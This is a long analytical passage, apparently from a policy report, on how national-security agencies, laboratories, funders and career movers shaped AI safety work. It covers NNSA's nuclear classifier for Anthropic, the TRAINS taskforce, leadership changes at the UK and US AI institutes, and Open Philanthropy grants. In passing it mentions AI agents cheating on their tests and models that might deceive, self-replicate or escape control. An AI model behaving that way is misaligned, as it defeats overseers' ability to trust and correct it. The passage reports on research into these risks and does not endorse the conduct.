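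After a year of this, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier. To check the classifier, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA's examples. NNSA reviewed the labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the process. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic didn't have to hand over its users' conversations.

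In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts concerned weapons. Such conversations are rare among real users, so false alarms matter much more in real use, and a test of a few hundred prompts can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. Once in use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations, including some about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, classified those as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

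The partnership clearly affected a safeguard that Anthropic uses. The company could have built a nuclear classifier from public sources, but only people with access to classified information could use it to tell Anthropic which signs mattered. The evidence that the outcome would have been different without this help is therefore stronger than it is for most of the individual careers. However, it shows only the influence of NNSA as an institution, since Anthropic thanked NNSA and the laboratories without naming anyone.

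#### What Anthropic could publish

Anthropic published its method and the classifier's scores, and offered to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. It has not published the results of NNSA's tests on the models. In its February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it ran no nuclear tests of its own and received only "high-level metrics and guidance" from NNSA. Anthropic may therefore know how well a model did without knowing exactly why.

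The same report gives biological results in detail. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on a long influenza task, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic would have treated as a sign of dangerous ability. Outside readers can dispute that threshold, compare the score with those of earlier models or ask how the graders worked, but they can't do this for the nuclear tests.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. Agencies had six months to phase it out. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported in March that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology.

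Later documents don't show whether the testing continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, has sections on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear ones. That could mean the partnership had ended, or only that Anthropic had nothing it was free to report. In a statement about working with the Energy Department on scientific research, Anthropic lists the classifier among "past projects", but the red-teaming could have continued after work on the classifier ended.

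### TRAINS

Los Alamos and NNSA each worked with one company, while the Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce, or TRAINS, is a standing arrangement among government agencies. NIST announced it on November 20, 2024, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, with the US institute as chair. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health.

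NIST said each member would "lend" its expertise, equipment and other resources. The members were to develop tests together, red-team models and assess national security risks. The institute needed the help, as its budget is $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Los Alamos received about 390 times that amount in federal research money in fiscal 2024. Even a much richer institute would have found it hard to hire its own nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber specialists and give each a classified workplace.

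The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was unusually specific about whom it lent to the taskforce, naming Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist who led its group on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who led its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Both were to keep working at the laboratory while representing it on the taskforce. Their backgrounds suggest that PNNL was offering knowledge of AI and how people use it at least as much as knowledge of weapons, which a list of member agencies would not show.

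NIST didn't say in its announcement who would design a particular test, or whether the taskforce would publish the results. The companies have made some of the institute's testing public. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, for example, lists biological red-teaming with the institute among its tests.

By May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies, but the institute that chaired it, now called CAISSI, was in a weaker position that fall. ABC News reported in November that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Less than two weeks before the ABC report, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) had described DualChem, a test the company Scale developed with CAISSI to help agencies judge the risks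 of AI in chemistry. Evidently a company could still publish a test it had developed with CAISSI while the center was not publishing its own research.

### People who changed jobs

All six laboratory employees named in the Los Alamos and PNNL documents worked for their laboratory when those documents came out. Generous moved toward AI work without changing employers. He was deputy leader of an information systems group in 2024 and had moved to the laboratory's National Security AI Office by December 2025.

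However, partnership announcements are a poor source on people who resigned. They name each side's current representatives, so a scientist who had left a laboratory for an AI company would appear, if at all, under the company's name. Counting those moves would require comparing laboratory staff lists and the affiliations on scientific papers over several years. Chris Fall brought an Energy Department background to the US institute, but as a former senior official rather than a laboratory scientist.

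### Less influence, or less visible influence

Experts on loan can give a company a test without passing on their home institution's norms. Anthropic keeps NNSA's results strictly secret as a condition of working with the agency, but it went on publishing detailed scores in biology. If it had adopted the nuclear laboratories' general caution, its biological reports would presumably have become less detailed. A nuclear scientist on the company's staff might have argued for less detail at every release, but NNSA's testers had no position inside the company from which to do so.

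Borrowing expertise also leaves the host dependent on the lender. Anthropic kept the classifier, but without its own tests for nuclear risk, it couldn't repeat NNSA's work on a new model if the government withdrew. Employees can also leave, but a president can't order them all to stop work within six months, as one could with government experts.

The claim that the laboratories had hidden influence is harder to test. Their scientists may have found a serious problem in a model and persuaded a company to fix it before release, and everyone involved might have had to keep quiet about it. They may also have attended a few meetings and changed nothing. Silence is about equally likely in either case, so it is weak evidence for or against the laboratories' influence.

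The public evidence that exists suggests the laboratories have had a narrow influence. The nuclear classifier changed a product, which a count of career moves would miss. Los Alamos produced useful advice about how to run a trial, but there is no sign yet that it changed an OpenAI model. The value of TRAINS is much harder to judge, because its members may be unable to publish their best work, but the same secrecy could also hide that the taskforce did very little.

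## AI safety institutes: did new staff change the mission, or the mission change the staff?

The American AI safety institute borrows experts from the national laboratories, but it and its British counterpart also recruit their own staff, including people from intelligence, defense research and biosecurity. While they were hiring, both institutes moved closer to national security. The newcomers may have caused this shift, or governments may have decided on it and then looked for people who suited it. Dates could help show which happened, because the newcomers could have caused the shift only if they arrived before it and had the authority to make it.

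From the start, both institutes were supposed to test whether AI models could help people make weapons or break into computers. The later changes were to their names, how much the American one published, and who gave it orders.

| Date | Mandate, name or control | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Both governments set up institutes | GCHQ's director sits on the advisory board of the British taskforce that came first |
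| February–April 2024 | | The US institute names its leaders, including Paul Christiano and Adam Russell |
| February 2025 | Britain changes "Safety" to "Security" | US director Elizabeth Kelly leaves |
| June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI | |
| Autumn 2025 | | Adam Beaumont, from GCHQ, takes over in Britain |
| April 2026 | White House officials start to co-manage CAISI | Collin Burns is out within days, and Chris Fall replaces him |
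| June 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations | |
| July–August 2026 | | Fall resigns. Beaumont returns to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete succeeds him |
| September–November 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI, and its staff start reporting informally to the White House | |

### Britain changed the name first

The British institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce. The director of GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications, sat on the taskforce's advisory board, so an intelligence chief could have influenced the institute before it launched. When the government launched the institute that November, it argued that only governments could test for national security dangers. GCHQ would probably have agreed, but ministers could have reached that view without its help, and without minutes or drafts nobody can say whose advice they took. The director also stayed at GCHQ,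 so this expertise was on loan, like that of the American laboratories.

The British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, saw the Security Institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning its attention to military uses of advanced AI.

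Beaumont, who had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director that autumn, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, whom the technology department had promoted. The institute's name had already changed by then, so Beaumont can't have changed it from inside, and the claim that he turned the institute toward security fails. He could have lobbied for the change from GCHQ, though there is no sign that he did. Transformer wrote that his appointment seemed to cement the focus on national security, which implies that the focus was already there.

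Beaumont may still have changed how the institute worked. At GCHQ he had overseen efforts to understand AI threats and speed up the responsible use of AI, according to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*. Someone with that background might, for example, have the institute check test results against secret intelligence about attackers, but no public document connects him to anything so specific. His published aims were general. He wanted the institute to become "a lasting authority on AI security" and government to "resist false certainty" about the coming decades. When he left, the institute thanked him for guiding it through rapid growth, but employers thank most departing directors in similar terms.

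The institute also kept the subjects that interest AI safety researchers most. In June 2026, with Beaumont still in charge, the AI Security Institute listed among its research areas alignment (whether AI systems behave as people intend), ways to control systems that don't, and models' ability to copy themselves. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team and had become the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, before Beaumont arrived from GCHQ. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Beaumont may well have learned as much from these colleagues as they did from him.

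The AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team is more mixed. A job advertisement for the team, *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, describes machine-learning researchers working alongside virologists, bacteriologists, behavioral scientists and long-standing specialists in chemical and biological policy. When such a team tests a model on virology, several people probably write the test, and it would be hard to say which field it came from.

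The engineer must be a British national and pass a security check, and may need a deeper one that typically requires about ten years' residence. These rules exclude most foreign AI researchers, but they don't favor former officials, because the institute will sponsor a newcomer's clearance. The British team can therefore recruit a virologist straight from a university, whereas Anthropic's biotechnology policy job was open only to people who already had a clearance or had recently held one.

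#### Beaumont's return to GCHQ

In August 2026 Beaumont went back to GCHQ and de Zoete became director. De Zoete had advised the government on AI, played a key part in setting up the institute and founded a technology company. Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, already worked at the institute. His government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, lists him as head of safety on the 2023 taskforce and most recently deputy director of the institute's research unit. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reports that he and de Zoete would both be joining the organization, so a count of career moves based on that report would wrongly include Burnikell's appointment.

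Both men were involved when the institute was founded, and neither seems to have had a career in intelligence. If the institute's leaders were chosen because of a security mandate, one would expect another official like Beaumont.

Beaumont's return is more relevant to the hypothesis that people who moved between these institutions brought an AI-risk framing into national security. He spent most of a year among people who study how AI systems might escape human control, then rejoined an intelligence agency. If GCHQ now tests its own AI for such behavior, he would be an obvious person to ask about it, but outsiders are unlikely to learn whether it does. Managing AI risks was also part of his job at GCHQ before he left, so he may already have had any concerns he took back.

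### The first American team

The American institute was given its duties before it had most of its staff. It existed partly to carry out the Commerce Department's responsibilities under Biden's executive order, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Kelly had become director in February 2024, and this April announcement named five more leaders, including Christiano, the alignment researcher whose framework had influenced Anthropic's scaling policy, as head of AI safety and Russell as chief vision officer.

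When the government hired Christiano, it was already interested in whether a model might escape human control, the subject an alignment researcher could be expected to bring to the institute. Biden's order had named deception and self-replication as dangers more than five months earlier. Christiano's move from AI safety research to an AI safety institute also isn't a crossover in the sense used here, although it did take his ideas into government. He may have brought a particular method, such as tying safeguards to test results. If so, it would most likely appear in the institute's first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, from 2024.

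Russell is a better example of a mover. NIST's *Adam Russell* (2024) describes him as a social anthropologist who spent over a decade in government and was a program manager at IARPA and DARPA. At IARPA he launched programs on enhancing intelligence and measuring trust. He later worked on forecasting, collective intelligence and human-AI teams at the University of Maryland, and helped start ARPA-H. The biography also lists him as the current director of an AI division at the University of Southern California, so he may have been on an IPA assignment or a similar arrangement.

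He meets several of the five conditions for carrying an idea. He had worked on trust and forecasting before he arrived, his job was to shape the institute's strategy, and a new institute has few habits to get in the way. But there is no practice to attribute to him. If the institute had run forecasting tournaments on AI progress, for instance, IARPA would be an obvious source. TRAINS, the taskforce that borrows classified workplaces from the laboratories, is much less distinctive, because any small agency without its own would have thought of doing that.

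### Biologists at the institute

In October 2024 the institute asked the public how to test AI models built for chemistry and biology and how to reduce their risks, FedScoop reported in *NIST narrows in on risks related to chem-bio AI models*. The notice, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), listed Stephanie Guerra at the Commerce Department as the contact for questions.

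Guerra is a biologist who had worked on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, among other subjects, at OSTP and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Aspen Security Forum's *Stephanie Guerra* also mentions a fellowship at the Council on Strategic Risks, where she looked for ways to end the threat of state biological weapons programs. Her stated interests included reducing the risk of catastrophic biological threats. The biography places her at RAND and doesn't mention Commerce, so she probably worked at RAND first.

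Her exact affiliation afterwards is less clear. An IPA assignee from RAND would have had the same Commerce address, so the 2024 notice shows where she was working but not who employed her. She also co-wrote *A Call for Built-In Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues), which NIST lists among its publications. NIST could list the paper if any of its 13 authors worked there, so the notice is better evidence of her connection with the institute.

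RAND could have influenced both the mission and the staffing. Its staff had helped draft the order that gave Commerce its AI duties, and a RAND biologist later worked on some of them. But people who had handled biosecurity at the White House were obvious candidates for this work wherever they went afterward, and nothing suggests that RAND arranged the biologist's move.

Anastasia Lambrou made a similar move, one of the clearest from biosecurity into AI safety on the American side. The Institute for Progress' *Anastasia Lambrou* describes Lambrou as a senior fellow at that think tank and the chemical and biological lead at CAISI. Lambrou had been an epidemic intelligence officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a senior adviser on pandemic prevention at OSTP, and had worked for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense.

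The biography doesn't give a start date, but the institute's biological work was under way by October 2024 and continued after the change of administration. In October 2025, Signature Science (2025) announced that CAISI had selected it to develop benchmarks for models' chemical and biological abilities, with orders worth up to $3 million. The same contractor helped write the virology tasks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If CAISI's tests resemble Anthropic's, the shared contractor would be a more likely explanation than Lambrou.

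A technical lead can decide much about a test, including what counts as a dangerous answer. NIST promised to post all relevant comments on its 2024 request, unedited. Anyone trying to trace a particular test to Guerra or Lambrou could first check those comments to see whether an outsider had already suggested it.

### A new mandate without a permanent director

Kelly announced her departure in early February 2025. NIST's director had stepped down at the start of the year, so neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent head, as Fortune (2025) noted in a report on feared layoffs.

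The administration then moved to rename the institute. An early plan kept "Safety" in the name and left the duties largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). By June it had dropped the word. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had operated under the guise of national security, in a statement quoted by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him taking a different tone in late May, when he told an audience that people want somewhere to ask, "Is this a safe model?"

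In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie treated the center as having kept its core mission under a new name. That was about right for biology. The center kept its tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, and still had to work with the intelligence agencies.

The mandate did narrow in one respect. Biden's order covered models that might deceive people or copy themselves. NIST now mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only as something to look for in adversaries' systems, a concern close to the one behind Alstott's TrojAI program at IARPA. American models that misbehave on their own get less attention. The staff evidently kept some interest in that problem, since the center's research blog has covered AI agents that cheat on their tests.

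The new mandate is hard to attribute to a security specialist inside the institute. A cabinet secretary announced it four months after the director had left, and Alstott, whose old program it resembles, was at RAND.

### Burns, Fall and the White House

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the center. Burns, an AI researcher, had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. He started on a Monday, and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post story summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were reportedly worried about his past at Anthropic, which was fighting the administration over military uses of its models. Some senior White House officials hadn't heard of the appointment beforehand.

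Other sources gave Mitchell a milder account, in which the department chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser whom OpenAI hired two months later, was certain that Anthropic was the reason and called the decision "a dumb but predictable own goal". He pointed out that Burns had given up valuable stock and moved across the country for the job.

In either version, Burns was gone before he could have changed anything. If the Post's account is right, the White House rejected him because of where he had worked, without waiting to see what he would do.

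His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. MeriTalk reports that he had also held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, overseen defense programs and national security at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Of the American center's directors, he came closest to being a national security appointee.

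On May 5, twelve days after news of Fall's selection, Commerce announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change from a policy that had put speed first. Fall can hardly have caused the change, because companies of that size don't usually negotiate such agreements in twelve days. Commerce must have started negotiating while the center was between directors, or before.

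The main decisions in June came from outside the center. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office points out that the order also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

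A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. One was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

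Later that month, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent quarreling over who should handle AI. It also described Fall holding technical meetings in Washington.

Fall's resignation became public on July 20, three months after he took over. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026), though in April the department had simply called him the "next Director". Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for three weeks, became acting head of the center as well. Commerce expected to announce a successor within weeks, but the post was still open in November.

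The center's name changed from CAISI to CAISSI as part of the government-wide switch to "Super Intelligence", so the change is even weaker evidence about its mission than the earlier renaming was. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) dates the president's order to September 29.

The reporting lines matter more. In about April, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, to help manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to both men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the move. By November, two former officials were describing an informal version of the arrangement.

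That fall, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's Senate confirmation hearing was only in July, so he had had little time to absorb the intelligence agencies' habits or carry them elsewhere.

### What the center went on publishing

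The center did not stop publishing altogether, as some reports said. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, a week after the Journal's story. The administration may have made an exception for Chinese models, though one case isn't enough to be sure. In December NIST was also taking comments on the center's draft guide to evaluating the uplift that AI gives people, with a deadline of February 22, 2027.

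A federal standards agency was now writing guidance on uplift trials, a type of test that biosecurity specialists had helped to develop for AI. Gryphon and OpenAI had been running them in biology about three years earlier. Lambrou's team may have brought the subject into the center, but by then anyone there could have read the published trials.

The pause in June may not have followed a biosecurity norm, though it could look that way from outside. Biologists also sometimes withhold hazardous results, and the Journal mentioned biological weapons among the administration's concerns. But the one official named as giving the instruction works on cybersecurity, and the pause covered whole reports, whereas the advisory board in the bird flu case had wanted to withhold only some details.

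A former intelligence official ran the British institute for most of a year, and it continued to publish research and release its testing software for free. The American center became less open, although it never had a director from an intelligence agency. Secrecy seems to have depended more on what the White House wanted than on the director's background.

### How well the hiring fitted the mandate

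Both governments changed the mission first, but it is less clear that they then hired people to suit it. Britain gave its security institute an intelligence official, followed by a political adviser. Commerce picked a machine-learning researcher and then a science administrator for a center that was supposed to concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks. A government hiring strictly for that mission would probably have chosen a specialist in at least one of those risks. The White House seems to have had firmer views about whom to reject than about whom to hire.

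The explanation that the mission changed the staff fits better at lower levels. An institute told to test AI models for biological weapons risks needs virologists and people like Lambrou, and it will hire some whatever they believe about AI. The institute had therefore chosen the subject before it hired the biologists, although they may have brought with them particular tests or rules for handling results.

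RAND's staff contributed to the order that gave the American institute its first duties, and GCHQ's director advised the British taskforce. If security and biodefense people influenced the institutes' missions, they most likely did so from outside, before the institutes existed, so a search of the institutes' staff lists would miss them.

### The argument over the turn to security

Khlaaf worried in 2025 that Britain would scrutinise AI systems only superficially in the name of security and give them "a clean chit before they are ready". Attackers can exploit weaknesses in advanced models and extract sensitive data from them, so Khlaaf wanted evaluation to be independent of industry partnerships. This criticism has some force, because the institute relies on companies for access to unreleased models and describes its close collaborations with them as an advantage. But without a law requiring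 companies to hand over models, it's hard to see how else the institute could test them before release.

Supporters of the turn can point out that staff with security clearances can learn what real attackers are trying to do, which university researchers can't. Security also has more political support than safety. The administration that revoked Biden's reporting rules kept the center's biological tests, and in 2025 CSIS recommended funding that work as part of a low-cost biodefense policy.

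Secrecy is easier to criticize than the choice of subject. In his June letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise but also asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. His reasons were largely competitive. The center's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about security flaws. Someone can support a larger role for the security agencies and still think a testing center is more useful when people can read its results.

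People also disagree about the move toward the White House. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), defenders think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that the administration was too open to outside interests for people to trust its oversight of AI.

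The center could use a patron, since its budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's. But letting a patron decide which results come out is a major concession in return for funding, particularly when the center's main value to the public is that it doesn't work for an AI company.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Under such a law, an administration could still choose the director but could not abolish the center without Congress.

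## Explanations that do not depend on the movers

Britain and the United States set the purposes of their AI safety institutes before hiring most of the staff, so those recruits can't be the reason either government wanted to test models for biological weapons risks. The same may be true of the think tanks, agencies and companies that movers joined earlier. A single funder could have caused both the moves and the institutional changes. Institutions could have hired people who already agreed with them, or models could have become so capable that somebody would have tested them anyway.

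### One funder in both fields

Open Philanthropy makes grants with money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It announced its present name, Coefficient Giving, on November 18, 2025, after all the grants described here (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Open Philanthropy groups advanced AI and pandemics together as *global catastrophic risks*.

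These grants are the basis for a common-cause argument:

1. Open Philanthropy supported many of the institutions that movers left and many that they joined.
2. It already saw AI and engineered pathogens as related dangers, and it favored grantees who took such dangers seriously.
3. The grantees would therefore have taken up this work whoever they hired.

If all three premises are true, a move from one grantee to another carries little, because both places already had the idea.

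| Recipient | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million (January 2019), $8 million (January 2021), $38.9 million (August 2021) | $101.9 million |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $16 million (January 2017), $20.2 million (September 2019), $10 million (later) | $46.2 million |
| RAND | $5.5 million (April 2023), $10.5 million (October 2023), $14 million (by May 2024), $2.5 million (April 2024), $6 million (after July 2024), $2.5 million (May 2025) | $41 million |
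| NTI | $6 million (October 2017), $1.9 million (after July 2018), $8 million (February 2020), $0.5 million (May 2020), $1.25 million (2021), $7.8 million (2023) | $25.5 million |
| Horizon and the fellowship it grew from | $2.9 million (January 2022), $11.8 million (2023) | $14.7 million |
| SecureBio | $0.6 million (earlier), $4 million (November 2024), $3.4 million (February 2025) | $8 million |

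Most of these figures come from grant pages published by Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The larger Horizon grant appears under Good Ventures' name in Grantable's funding summary, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. CSET put its last grant at $42 million, the number newspapers tend to use. The table is incomplete and totals about $237 million.

The first premise is therefore easy to support for nonprofits. Matheny, Buchanan and Chhabra all worked at CSET, Alstott and Guerra at RAND, and Sandbrink had ties to both Johns Hopkins and NTI. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* also lists $6.5 million for the Council on Strategic Risks, where Guerra had a fellowship, and $4.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, where Lambrou had worked. Those two grants date from November 2024 and January 2025, so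 they can't explain anything Guerra or Lambrou learned there earlier.

Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for its grants support the second premise. Its 2017 grant to Johns Hopkins, which it called its largest so far in biosecurity (Open Philanthropy, 2017), partly funded an initiative on pathogens that could cause a global catastrophe. *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security — Biosecurity, Global Health Security* describes a 2019 renewal that also covered such risks. Open Philanthropy gave NTI credit for seeming open to working on these risks (*Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support*). It also had particular confidence in Cameron, who had joined NTI seven months before the grant.

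The reasoning about AI was more explicit. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy agreed with former Navy secretary Richard Danzig that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, which doesn't prevent accidents. It hoped policymakers would come to share its concern about accidents and arms races involving advanced AI. Open Philanthropy was paying to bring this AI-risk framing into national security before CSET had a record of its own.

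NTI gained a person and the money for a new line of work at the same time. Jaime Yassif, the Open Philanthropy program officer who had investigated the 2017 grant, later joined NTI as a senior fellow to carry out projects under a new $1.9 million grant, according to NTI. If NTI then did more about catastrophic biological risks, someone looking only at careers would credit Yassif, but Open Philanthropy's funding would fit the dates equally well. Yassif stayed within biosecurity and so isn't a mover, but the same problem comes up whenever a funder pays for a post that its former employee fills.

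The gifts to RAND show that the third premise is the weak one. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend them. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* says he used the first $5.5 million to start a technology policy training program and a research fund. According to Open Philanthropy, he put $6 million into the Technology and Security Policy Center, which Alstott had founded. Another Open Philanthropy page says he put $14 million into biosecurity, including training people for the field. The October 2023 gift also supported RAND's graduate school and a center for research on China, so not all the money went to catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy lists that gift's uses without giving an amount for each.

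Open Philanthropy cited Matheny's record at IARPA, CSET and the White House as a reason for its $2.5 million gift of April 2024. RAND might well have received much less under a different president. If so, Matheny's arrival caused RAND to take up some of this work by helping it attract the grants. Open Philanthropy's funding would still be part of the cause, but it wouldn't explain the work independently of Matheny.

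Open Philanthropy was not the only source of money. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes about $38 million from a collaborative funding initiative for METR and RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry group, supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test through a separate fund, according to its *Latest from the FMF*. RAND's four federally funded centers spent far more federal research money in 2024 than Open Philanthropy gave RAND in all these gifts.

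The common-cause argument is weaker still outside the nonprofits. The nuclear weapons agency tested Claude using its own staff and secret information, and Gryphon worked for AI companies under contract. A philanthropist's worries may have reached those institutions indirectly, but no known grant funded this work.

### The conflict-of-interest criticism

Critics have mostly asked whether the grants were proper. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation from October 2023, found Horizon fellows in the offices of four senators involved in AI legislation, in two congressional committees and in several federal departments. Horizon grew out of Open Philanthropy's own fellowship. Open Philanthropy listed 15 fellows in the 2022 group, working on AI or biosecurity. Their placements included two at the Johns Hopkins center and one each at NTI, CSET,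 the Pentagon's policy office and the health department.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended several of the gifts to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board at the time. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. Raji also thought that talk of catastrophe would distract lawmakers from problems such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

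Open Philanthropy replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares. It argued that rules for the most advanced models would mainly burden the largest companies. Moskovitz promised to give any return from Anthropic to philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred a stake reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner. RAND said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings.

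These replies deal better with personal profit than with influence. David Skaggs, a former chair of the congressional ethics office's board, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from, which people can support without suspecting anyone of dishonesty. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship was open to people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, though they needn't hold any particular worldview. People can be interested in a risk without believing it is large, but presumably few who thought the subject was nonsense applied.

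Another reply to the charge that Open Philanthropy bought people's opinions is that donors often back people who already agree with them. Matheny had published on human extinction a decade before the first of these grants. On April 19, 2023, Alstott sent a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations, and said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff. Open Philanthropy's first $5.5 million for RAND's technology work dates from the same month, so the money is unlikely to have produced the proposal, though RAND may have known the grant was coming.

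But a donor can change what officials hear without changing anyone's mind, by paying people who already share its worries to work full-time in Washington. The reply therefore makes it more plausible that movers held the idea before the move, which is the first condition for carrying it, and less plausible that their ideas would have had the same reach without the donor.

### Hiring people who already agreed

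Selection can explain a change even when there is no shared funder. It fully explains the change only if the institution wanted the practice before the hire and other candidates could have done roughly the same job. People who invoke selection usually show that the institution already wanted the practice, but assume that other candidates could have done the job.

CSET is a good case for checking both. Open Philanthropy funded it partly because Matheny was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies", so it clearly chose him for views it already held. But it also thought no one else combined those views with government experience to the same degree. Open Philanthropy had some reason to exaggerate this when justifying a large grant, but it also listed dependence on Matheny as a risk and said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

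Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million, so it evidently thought the center could do without him. Dewey Murdick, who was running CSET by 2023, had also been an IARPA program manager. This is better evidence than a job advertisement that others could do Matheny's job, but it comes from two years after the founding. By then Matheny had assembled the team that made him replaceable, including Murdick, so it doesn't follow that somebody else could have started CSET in 2019.

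The following kinds of evidence would help to tell selection from carrying in other cases:

| Evidence | If the mover carried the practice | If the institution selected for it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and budgets from before the hire | They don't include it | They include it, perhaps with money set aside |
| The other finalists | They had different priorities | They had proposed much the same thing |
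| Colleagues' first reaction | Some resisted, and the mover had to persuade them | They had been waiting for someone to do it |
| A long vacancy before the hire | Nobody started the work | Other staff started without the new person |
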